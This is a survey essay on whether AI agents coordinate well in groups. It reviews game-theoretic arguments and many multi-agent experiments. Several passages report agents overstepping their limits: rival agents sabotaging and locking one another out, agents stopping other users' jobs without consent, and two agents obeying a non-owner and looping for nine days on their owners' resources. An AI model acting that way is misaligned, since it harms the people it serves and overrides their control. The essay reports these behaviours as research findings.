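The solution with one announcer works only if the announcer has no reason to lie, and a little rivalry is enough to give it one. Suppose each freight company gains an extra 0.5 for every competitor that moves and fails. Everyone moving is still an equilibrium, because a company that stays behind while the other nine move gets 12 + 4.5 = 16.5, less than 20. But an agent that has decided to stay earns 16.5 if it can persuade the others to move and only 12 if it can't. It will therefore announce a move whatever it intends to do, so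 the other agents learn nothing from the announcement.

Side payments raise a different difficulty, which is that either side may break the deal. Suppose one company has old software and would gain 10 from a joint move but 12 from staying. The other nine would gain 8 each from the move, or 72 in total, so they can afford to pay it 5 to join. If they pay first, it can keep the money and stay, ending up with 17 instead of 15. If they promise to pay afterwards and the move is hard to reverse, they have no reason to pay once it has moved. Easier communication doesn't change either temptation. The deal has to be enforceable, and so does any agreement to use the coordinator, which works only if companies can't take back control of their agents halfway through.

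Krier accepts this. Automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have performed, and reputation systems could handle many small deals. But if the trucking company refuses to pay for using your street, a court must be able to make it pay, and Krier calls enforcement of contracts a "non-negotiable role for the state". The state's own promises are even harder to enforce, because no outside body can stop a government from breaking them. The bargaining view therefore depends on some of the institutions that agents lack according to the structural view.

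Private information can also prevent a trade that would benefit both sides, even when negotiating is free. Suppose a company would sell a dock slot for anything above 4 and thinks a buyer is equally likely to value it at 10 or 20. Asking for 20 brings an expected gain of 8, and asking for 10 brings a certain gain of 6, so the company asks for 20 and half the time loses a sale that would have helped both sides. The buyer's agent can say that the slot is worth only 10 to its principal, but it would say the same if the slot were worth 20. A fixed price of 8 would save this sale. In general, though, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' valuations are private and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

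Hammond and colleagues infer that general advances in AI may not solve such failures by default, because the failures come from incentives and not from a lack of skill. They also see a possible solution, since software agents might be able to reveal private information verifiably, which people can rarely do. Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with sellers who demand absurd prices. Homeowners facing a developer would each privately state the lowest price they would accept, and software would combine these into one group offer. A homeowner who exaggerated would risk losing the deal and would gain nothing if it went through, because everyone would receive the same price. That would weaken the incentive to hold out, though the 1983 result would still apply in some cases.

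Making it easier to act can even create coordination failures. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when an agent can write a customised job application with almost no effort, every applicant has reason to send more. Employers then receive a flood of applications and find it harder to pick the right person. The effort of applying used to indicate who really wanted the job. They suggest that platforms may have to make applying harder again, for example by charging for each post.

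Imas and Krishnan tested the bargaining view by having AI agents trade. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. Barter worked among a few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half the transactions succeeded. Adding a central planner or letting agents issue IOUs helped only slightly. The agents could explain that money would solve the problem, yet they never turned the IOUs into money. When Imas and Krishnan gave them an exchange with money, every trade succeeded. Twelve agents trading directly form 66 possible pairs, but with an exchange each agent needs only one connection. The result supports the idea, central to the bargaining view, that good organisation can fix the problem, but it counts against the hope that capable agents will build that organisation unprompted.

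### What the structural argument proves

The structural argument shows that good agents can fail together, but not that they usually will. A game with two incompatible solutions leads to failure only if agents start with different expectations and can't reconcile them in time. The driving experiment created these conditions by training the two copies on opposite rules and giving them no way to talk. The experiment can't show how often agents in real use will meet under such conditions, and Hammond and colleagues call it a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving.

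Agents also lack institutions at present, but engineers could build them. Exchanges now have automatic circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, and agents could have similar brakes, or reputation records. Anthropic says its results don't suggest the failures are permanent, only that they won't fix themselves. Some of its evidence also supports the view that better agents could solve the problem, since its newer models reached truces far more often when their instructions conflicted.

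The structural view is right in its modest form, which holds that individual skill and loyalty are not enough to prevent coordination failures. Most people on the other side accept this. Chopra says so outright, and much of Krier's essay is about institutions. The stronger claim, that better agents won't make much difference, depends on facts about how agents behave and does not follow from the theory.

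### Two disputes about facts

One dispute is whether improvements in agents' capability can keep up with growth in group size. In a stag hunt that succeeds only if everyone takes part, agents need more confidence in each member as the group grows. More capable agents would therefore have to become more predictable to one another at least as quickly as the required confidence rises.

Early evidence points both ways. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had language models choose between two arbitrary opinions. One agent at a time saw everyone's current opinion and picked again. The probability of choosing the first opinion roughly followed

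P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the first opinion's share of the group minus the second's, and β measures the pull of the majority. With a 60–40 split, an agent joins the majority about 69% of the time if β is 2 and 80% of the time if β is 3.5. For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. That requirement rises slowly, but in most of the models the pull itself weakened as the group grew.

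De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Across models, the limit grew exponentially with scores on a test of general knowledge. These models are now old. The task also had no safe option like the hare in a stag hunt, so an agent lost nothing by joining a minority. In a stag hunt, following the majority can help or hurt, because an agent that copies a majority of movers will just as readily copy a majority of stayers.

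The other dispute is whether similarity between agents helps them coordinate. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another, and in their driving experiment the two identical copies almost always cleared the road. Anthropic warns that similar agents tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Making the same choice helps when two cars need to pull over to the same side, but it could also send two million agents to the same ticket sale. The effect of similarity in practice depends partly on how alike agents remain after different companies give them different instructions and information.

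## Whether more capable models coordinate better in larger groups

Suppose a laboratory replaces one agent that serves sixteen researchers with sixteen agents that serve one researcher each. The agents now have to divide the work and can get in each other's way. Each answers only to its own researcher and may serve that person at the others' expense. Each also knows only what its researcher told it and what the other agents pass on. If the sixteen agents do worse than the one, any of these changes could be the cause. A more capable model might help with some of them and not others. For example, it could be much better at passing on information but no more willing to give up its researcher's share of a budget.

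Most experiments on groups of AI agents change at least two of these factors at once. Few compare several models at several group sizes, which is necessary to learn whether more capable models can overcome the added difficulty of coordinating in larger groups.

### More agents with a shared goal

Giving every agent the same goal removes the conflict between principals. Anthropic did this with swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. The swarms ran on five of Anthropic's Claude models: the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and the most recent, Sonnet 5.

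Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for the two older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, though largely because their agents hardly worked together. A typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files and left other agents' files alone. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share while its agents worked on the same files.

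This is some of the best evidence that newer models cope better with large groups. But keeping to separate files works only for projects that split into separate parts, so Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview may have avoided the hard coordination problem instead of solving it. General capability doesn't explain the pattern well, because Sonnet 5 belongs to a less capable line of models than Mythos Preview. Merged changes also aren't necessarily useful, since every swarm produced a bad game with baffling controls and a steep learning curve. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

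Anthropic also had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task that divides easily. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged which flaws were real and new. A swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens. The swarm therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the lone agents.

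However, Anthropic had told the lone agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, and about half of the swarm's finds lay outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic judges that the swarm and the lone agents found a similar number of flaws per token. So the swarm's advantage came mostly from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, and it isn't clear how much its agents needed to communicate to do that. They did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, but a model that is better at finding flaws would probably have found more even without coordination between agents.

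A fair test of teamwork has to give the team and the single agent the same computing budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine models and six sets of tasks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program pooled their answers. In the second, a central agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated among themselves. The fourth combined a central agent with some direct discussion. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations.

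Compared with a single agent, teams did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, with a central agent, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks in the game *Minecraft*, with agents that worked separately. On average, teams did 0.3% worse. The results depended mainly on whether the task could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. But in *Minecraft*, a single agent took three turns to look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object, while a team split the same job into separate assignments and used its budget discussing them.

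Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents begins to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for teammates to correct, so this estimate is not evidence that strong models coordinate badly. *PACE* (2026) describes the figure as a ceiling on gains, not a level of capability below which coordination fails. It also warns that the tasks single agents did well on differ in many other ways from those they did badly on.

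The 45% estimate has exceptions in both directions. Single agents succeeded 63% of the time on a set of office tasks, yet teams that debated did 5.6% better. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, but teams with a central agent did 19% worse. Kim and colleagues derive the estimate from a statistical term that becomes much less certain when they allow for similarities between results from the same set of tasks.

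In the study, the number of reasoning turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team about triples the turns. On a fixed budget, this leaves each agent less for the task itself. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents when they debated, and gained little beyond five when a central agent directed them.

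A better communication system can reduce that burden. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post messages to a shared store and search it. Each search returns a limited number of messages, so an agent has no more to read in a large group than in a small one. The search ranks messages higher if other agents cite them often. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, and the group could continue after losing members midway. This supports the part of the bargaining view that relies on better protocols, at least for agents that share a goal.

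### More principals

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users want different things from one resource. It used 77 scenarios in four environments, and 74 of them form a benchmark called MAMUBench. In the shared-budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of AI computing that is too small for all their jobs. In the merge queue, four programmers want their fixes in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all. In the clinic, urgent patients need same-day appointments but the calendar is full, so an agent must rebook a routine patient for another time. In the personal-assistant environment, up to 16 people place a group order or book a trip together.

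Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, one agent serving all the users, with peer-to-peer teams, in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. They also ran silent teams, in which the separate agents could not message one another. The table shows results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

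| Environment and model | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Team with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Shared budget, Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merge queue, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Merge queue, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84% | 71% | 95% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% | 92% |

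The personal-assistant environment tested whether the final order or booking followed one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators did so about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams.

The more capable model had the better team in most of these comparisons, but whether its team also came closer to its coordinator's score depends on how one measures the gap. In the shared budget, Opus 5's team beat Sonnet 5's by 18 points, but it trailed its own coordinator by 34 points, while Sonnet 5's team trailed its coordinator by 20. As a fraction of the coordinator's score, Opus 5's team did somewhat better, with 47% against 38%.

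A more basic problem in larger teams was that many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted on the shared budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, it fell from 82% to 25%. On average, a Sonnet 5 team of four had between two and three active agents, and a team of sixteen had fewer than two. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. The team sizes used different scenarios, which may explain some of the decline.

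Rivalry explains less of this than one might expect. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5's agents did so about once every two episodes, and Opus 5's never did. But episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, presumably because an agent was at least deciding which jobs mattered most.

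In the shared budget, every version of a team lead raised the score at every team size, by between 13 and 57 points. The lead was an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and the other agents were told to accept its decisions. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. This comparison slightly favors the lead, because the coordinator had no such instructions. Still, the result suggests that the leaderless teams could do the work but lacked an agent responsible for setting priorities.

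In the merge queue, teams did worse with a lead who had no guidance. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5's team fell from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5's from 55% to 44%. Once everyone knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead had announced which fix to drop, the teams reached 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. These remedies were tested in only about five trials per scenario, but the improvements are large.

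A coordinator differs from a team in the number of agents, the number of principals per agent and the information each agent has, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of having more principals. Paliskara and colleagues did not test sixteen agents that all served one user. Their remedies also require someone with the authority to appoint a lead or set an order of priority, and the researchers note that systems that arise on their own may have no such person.

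Anthropic tested a sharper conflict with a fixed group size, in which three agents had to convert one program into three different languages. It ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, sometimes after a tournament between the rival versions.

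This is strong evidence that newer models can be much better at resolving a conflict among a few agents. However, agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. Even if three agents reach a truce after each has seized a system and given it back, the owner might reasonably prefer that they had talked first.

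Outside such experiments, an agent may not know whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with email, chat and lasting memory. Each agent had an owner, but twenty researchers could give the agents instructions and try to make them fail. In one case, a researcher who was not their owner asked two agents to keep replying to each other. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens before an owner intervened. They also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for.

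Shapira and colleagues report case studies, which show that such failures can happen but not how often. Two agents were enough to produce the loop, so it isn't an effect of large groups. It is closer to a problem of authority, because the agents spent their owners' resources on a stranger's request and had no stopping point.

### Weaker information

Paliskara and colleagues varied how the facts arrived at the clinic, which makes it possible to separate information from the other causes. In half the scenarios, a single call contained everything about a patient's urgency. In the other half, the facts came in over two to five calls, some from other people such as relatives. The table below shows how far each peer-to-peer team trailed its coordinator.

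| Model | Gap when facts came together | Gap when facts were scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4 points | 36 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 points | 25 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 4 points | 15 points |
| Opus 5 | 12 points | 14 points |
| Qwen3.8-max | 10 points | 8 points |

For the two GPT models, scattered information accounts for almost the whole gap. The comparison is imperfect because facts from several callers can also end up with several agents. GPT-5.6-sol had the best coordinator of the five in the scattered scenarios, at 93%, but also the widest gap. It did the task very well when it had all the facts, but it was not good at gathering them from other agents.

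Opus 5 teams had a different weakness. In 80% of the cases where they missed a patient in the scattered scenarios, some agent eventually had every relevant fact, but no agent booked the patient in time. Better communication would not have helped much in those cases, and messages may have made things worse. Opus 5 teams that could not message each other but could still read shared patient notes succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for teams that could do both. The most effective remedy was to tell agents plainly not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on what other callers told them, and to book before the call ended.

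In the personal-assistant environment, agents often placed orders before seeing the key request. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of episodes but had seen it by checkout in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent check out, which had worked for the shared budget, achieved 47%, almost the same as the plain rerun.

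Anthropic tested information sharing more directly by giving four agents a common goal and different facts. The agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and facts that only one agent held pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time in 400 episodes. Groups running on other models were correct 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models understood the evidence, but agents in the groups failed to share it or to take it seriously when another agent shared it.

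*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) finds that breakdowns between paired models begin with a failure of grounding (establishing a shared understanding) rather than with faulty reasoning. Studies of human groups have found the same failure.

False information can also harm a group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could catch the liar in a contradiction. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Capability seems to help most clearly when an agent has to weigh what others tell it.

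The results of Liu and colleagues' stag hunts among language models need more careful reading because the researchers reversed some agents' choices. In the main setting, five agents chose in turn, and the hunt succeeded if at least three hunted stag. The researchers decided in advance which agents to reverse. If one of these agents chose stag, the program announced that the agent had chosen hare, made up a justification, and played hare instead.

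Hunts succeeded 97% of the time when the program reversed the choice of one agent in five, but only 12% of the time when it reversed four. Most of this drop came from the reversals themselves rather than from a loss of trust among the agents. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of them, only one stag hunter is left and the hunt must fail. If the program had carried out the agents' original choices, 78% of the hunts would still have succeeded.

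The false reports may also have done some harm, since agents chose stag less often as the number of reversed agents rose. But the program changed the reports and the actions together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reports. It had no matching five-agent groups without reversals, and every group ran on a single model. An operator can't conclude from failed hunts alone that the agents had stopped trying to cooperate, because a fault between an agent's choice and its action can make hunts fail too.

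### Comparing models in pairs

Experiments with two agents can't show how models behave in large groups, but they rule out group size as an explanation for differences between models. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns entries from a database of AI risks into short scenarios with the structure of a simple game. The current version has 1,535 scenarios. Each of 15 models played both sides of every scenario, with no communication between the two sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of all scenarios and in 57% of the stag hunts.

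More capable models did not reliably do better. In the stag hunts, GPT-5.2 reached the best outcome 31% of the time, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4o and 79% for Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model that always picks the friendlier-sounding option will do very well against a copy of itself, so Llama's result doesn't show that it understood its partner better. When Cobben and colleagues examined the reasoning of four models, they found more talk of maximising one's own payoff before bad outcomes and more talk of the general good before good ones.

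Adding a mediator improved outcomes more than most differences between models did. Cobben and colleagues added to the stories a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. Across six models, this raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. The mediator existed only in the text, so the result shows how models respond to a mediator they have been told to trust, not whether rival companies would trust one.

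Other studies of small groups have found equally little connection with capability. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could coordinate by leaving notes in a shared store, though nobody told them to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 50 of 50 trials, and the company's much weaker GPT-5-nano did so in 45 of 49. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in 40 of 40, but Sonnet 5 in only 2 of 50, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything in the store. (The two Anthropic models also ran with different effort settings, which may account for part of their difference.)

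Models apparently had more trouble starting to coordinate than reading the notes. A model may be able to coordinate but still not make the first move, and whether it does depends more on training than on intelligence. Sonnet 5's coordinating ability is hard to describe as a single level because it varied so much with the setting. It was the best of five models at sharing code in Anthropic's swarms, but it almost never coordinated through the shared store, and most of its agents sat idle in the larger shared-budget teams.

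*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on nine problems with unfamiliar partners. Neither a more capable model nor more reasoning reliably improved the results. In one game, a Gemini agent recognised that any convention for signalling to its partner would be arbitrary, then chose one anyway and described it as natural. More reasoning gave the agent a better justification for its convention, but its partner still had no way to guess which one it had chosen.

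*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) compares pairs of models with teams. Each model played one-shot games with copies of itself, without exchanging messages, and was told that the other players were copies. In pairs, many models beat the equilibrium benchmark in most games. In teams they were far less reliable, and most fell below the benchmark when they had three options instead of two. Model size did not predict success.

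### What the results mean for the two views

The best evidence for the bargaining view, the view that better agents will solve coordination, comes from problems of information and open conflict. Mythos 5 was far ahead of the other models at bringing out hidden facts, and it nearly always reached a truce. Newer models also merged more of their work in large swarms. Supporters of this view can fairly say that problems that looked fundamental with one generation of models had largely disappeared with the next.

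The evidence for the structural view is stronger where an agent has to take the initiative or set priorities for everyone. Strong models still did worse in separate teams than as coordinators, and many agents in the larger teams never acted. The fix was usually a lead, a priority order or a rule about reading messages, and the researchers supplied it in each case. This fits the trading experiment by Imas and Krishnan, in which agents could explain why they needed money but didn't create it.

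These remedies also weaken the pessimistic version of the structural view, which holds that failures are an unavoidable result of using many agents. In the clinic, three instructions took Opus 5's teams from performing well below the coordinator to well above it, without a better model or fewer principals. Finding the right instructions is difficult, however, because a remedy that worked in one environment did nothing in another.

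### Groups of a hundred or more

Few experiments include as many as a hundred agents, and fewer still involve conflicting goals. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that simulations of economic and strategic behaviour remain small, and many are markets with only two agents. De Marzo and colleagues studied groups of up to a thousand, but they used older models and gave the agents no safe option.

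*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which a hundred agents earned wages, ran businesses and bought food in a model of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. The program tracked every rupee. When the rate of tourist arrivals was twelve times higher, business revenue was 4.6 times higher, but wages were almost unchanged and owners repriced about 0.3% of their menu items. When 20 random agents received a gift of 5,000 rupees, they still held about 97% of it nearly two weeks later, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of such a windfall.

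Each of these agents' caution was defensible, but together they produced an economy in which money hardly circulated. It isn't clear that this counts as a coordination failure, because Regmi and colleagues did not show that everyone would have been better off with more spending. They also note that owners rarely used the tool for changing prices, so a simple reminder might have changed the result.

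The town experiment provides more evidence about the choice of model than about the number of agents. Replacing one small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with another, gpt-oss-20b, changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. But neither model is close to the most capable available, and a difference between two models doesn't show that the more capable one coordinates better. Regmi and colleagues had also planned to vary the number of agents but dropped that test. About 95% of invitations to talk failed, mainly because the platform limited the number of conversations, so the failure rate isn't evidence that the agents were unsociable.

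Results from small groups are hard to extend to a 100-agent version of the freight companies' problem, in which each agent must be about 99.5% sure that each of the others will do its part. Most experiments could not show whether agents were that reliable. Paliskara and colleagues usually ran 20 episodes per scenario, and an agent that does its part only 95% of the time has about a one in three chance of doing so in all 20.

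A high success rate in a small group can fall quickly as the group grows. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce, which required all three to agree, in 98% of episodes. If the agents decided independently, each would agree about 99.3% of the time, and a hundred such agents would all agree only about half the time. The rate in real groups would probably differ, because agents running on the same model are unlikely to decide independently.

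## Whether similar agents coordinate better or fail together

Many AI agents run on the same few models, so the agents in a group are often nearly identical. This similarity can help when they must all make the same choice, but it can hurt when they must make different ones.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a letter or a city. In one version, players earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in another for giving a different answer. When rewarded for matching, copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

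Choosing different answers should be easier than choosing the same one, since two players who each pick one of 26 letters at random will differ about 96% of the time. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but copies of one model are likely to pick the same obscure answer.

### When agents must match

People often match without talking by choosing an option that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match once in a hundred tries, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100, even though 37 would work just as well. Focal points don't help players who must choose differently. If two people win by naming different sides of a coin, heads stands out to both, but they don't know which of them should say it.

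*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose options by their order or central position, which failed when the obvious answer depended on culture. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or outperformed people.

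Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups, but more reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so this habit didn't help the agents match. Shared habits produce a match only if the agents also see the problem in the same form.

In a stag hunt, agents have to coordinate on a risky option. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested a four-player version. Agents running on four different models never cooperated when they couldn't communicate, while a group made up of two pairs, each from one model family, cooperated 52% of the time. This fits the idea that similarity helps, but it was a pilot study, and the two groups also differed in which models they included. Letting each agent send a single word raised the rates to 97%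 and 100%, a larger effect than that of similarity.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested a situation closer to the freight companies' problem. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played a 20-round stag hunt with the freight companies' payoffs. The hunt succeeded only if all ten joined, and the agents couldn't exchange messages. If the agents had chosen independently, each would have needed about 94.5% confidence that each of the others would join for hunting stag to be worthwhile, yet the copies usually hunted stag. Even when they saw no other agent's individual choices, they earned about 81% of the maximum, with later rounds counting slightly less, compared with 60% for hunting hare throughout.

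However, the prompt included the claim that when the group coordinates on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". This encouragement may have served as a focal point, because all ten agents read it. A freight company might not give its agent such advice, and its agent wouldn't know whether the other nine had received it.

### When agents must spread out

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described the opposite problem, using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the bar is pleasant only if at most 60 come. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that the people can't make arrangements in advance and must decide from past attendance alone.

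Suppose 100 identical agents use the same forecast to decide whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. If it predicts 50 visitors, all 100 go and the bar is packed. If it predicts 70, nobody goes. Any shared forecast will be wrong, however good its data, because the agents' response makes it false. When Arthur gave his simulated customers a variety of forecasting rules, attendance hovered around 60.

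Agents that toss separate coins also do much better than identical forecasters. If each goes with probability 0.5, attendance averages 50 and exceeds 60 only about 2% of the time, but ten seats are empty on an average night. Raising the probability to 0.6 would increase average attendance to 60, but the bar would be overcrowded almost half the time.

Current models still crowd together in this way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 16 agents each submit one job to either of two simulated servers, one able to process six jobs per round and the other two. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When they could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups chose the larger server, the ten it rejected switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting switched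 back. When the researchers hid the traffic, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

In another version, the larger server had recovered from a failure but the status report still listed it as down. The researchers showed the last nine agents a record of a successful request there. In all 24 trials of one set with Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent then chose the larger server. Six jobs finished and the smaller server stood idle, although the two servers could have finished eight. Each agent had a two in three chance of success, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed at the smaller server. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused.

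Anthropic found similar crowding in more open-ended work. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In another experiment, each agent had to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though the agents could talk to one another.

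In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents with no other way to coordinate set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. The agents' similarity probably wasn't the only cause, because an agent that asks less often than its rivals may get fewer slots. Even very different agents would therefore have had a reason to compete this way.

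### Overload and the "tribes"

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compared AI agents with random choice in a small El Farol game. Four agents shared a resource that could serve two at a time. Agents running on larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and agents running on smaller models did so in 53.8%. Agents that each decided by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

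The incentives explain part of the overload that Mori and Johnson attribute to agents reasoning alike and therefore acting together. An agent won a point by requesting the resource when there was room or by holding back during an overload. If all four randomised to win as often as possible, each would make a request about 65% of the time, and they would overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. By that standard, the smaller models did about as well as self-interested players could be expected to, and only the larger models did clearly worse. Even that difference is uncertain, because the runs also differed in the personalities the researchers gave the agents and in how they added randomness. In groups of three sharing a single unit, optimistic agents caused an overload in 89% of rounds and cautious ones in 25%.

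Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents from all 43 runs into three groups, which they call tribes. The largest, with 48% of the agents, made requests in about 85% of rounds and rarely succeeded. Another 27% made requests in about 59% of rounds and did best. The remaining 25% usually held back, and their longest wait for the resource averaged about 74 rounds. The word "tribe" is misleading, because the groups come from a statistical analysis done after the games, and the agents didn't form alliances.

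In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven tiny language models predicted demand for a shared resource. They did form real groups, but because a rule in the program moved each agent towards others with a similar disposition. They usually split into two groups of three and one agent on its own. A group of three that acts together fits within a capacity of four but overloads a capacity of two. Overall, diverse models that learned from experience caused more overloads than a simple baseline when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, and fewer overloads when it could serve more.

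Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and only two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software. But the "identical" agents in the baseline made independent random choices, with the probability already set to suit the capacity, and weren't copies of a model reasoning from the same data. The result therefore supports randomisation rather than identical models.

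### Resources that can run out

Some shared resources regrow, so taking too much today leaves less for everyone later. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known test of this problem for language models. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents take turns fishing and talking for 12 simulated months or until the fish run out. Few of the models originally tested kept the fish alive. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger closed models survived more often.

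Newer models can still fail a similar test. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model share an energy reserve that partly refilled each round. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others took. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%, all three models overdrew the reserve and had worse service later.

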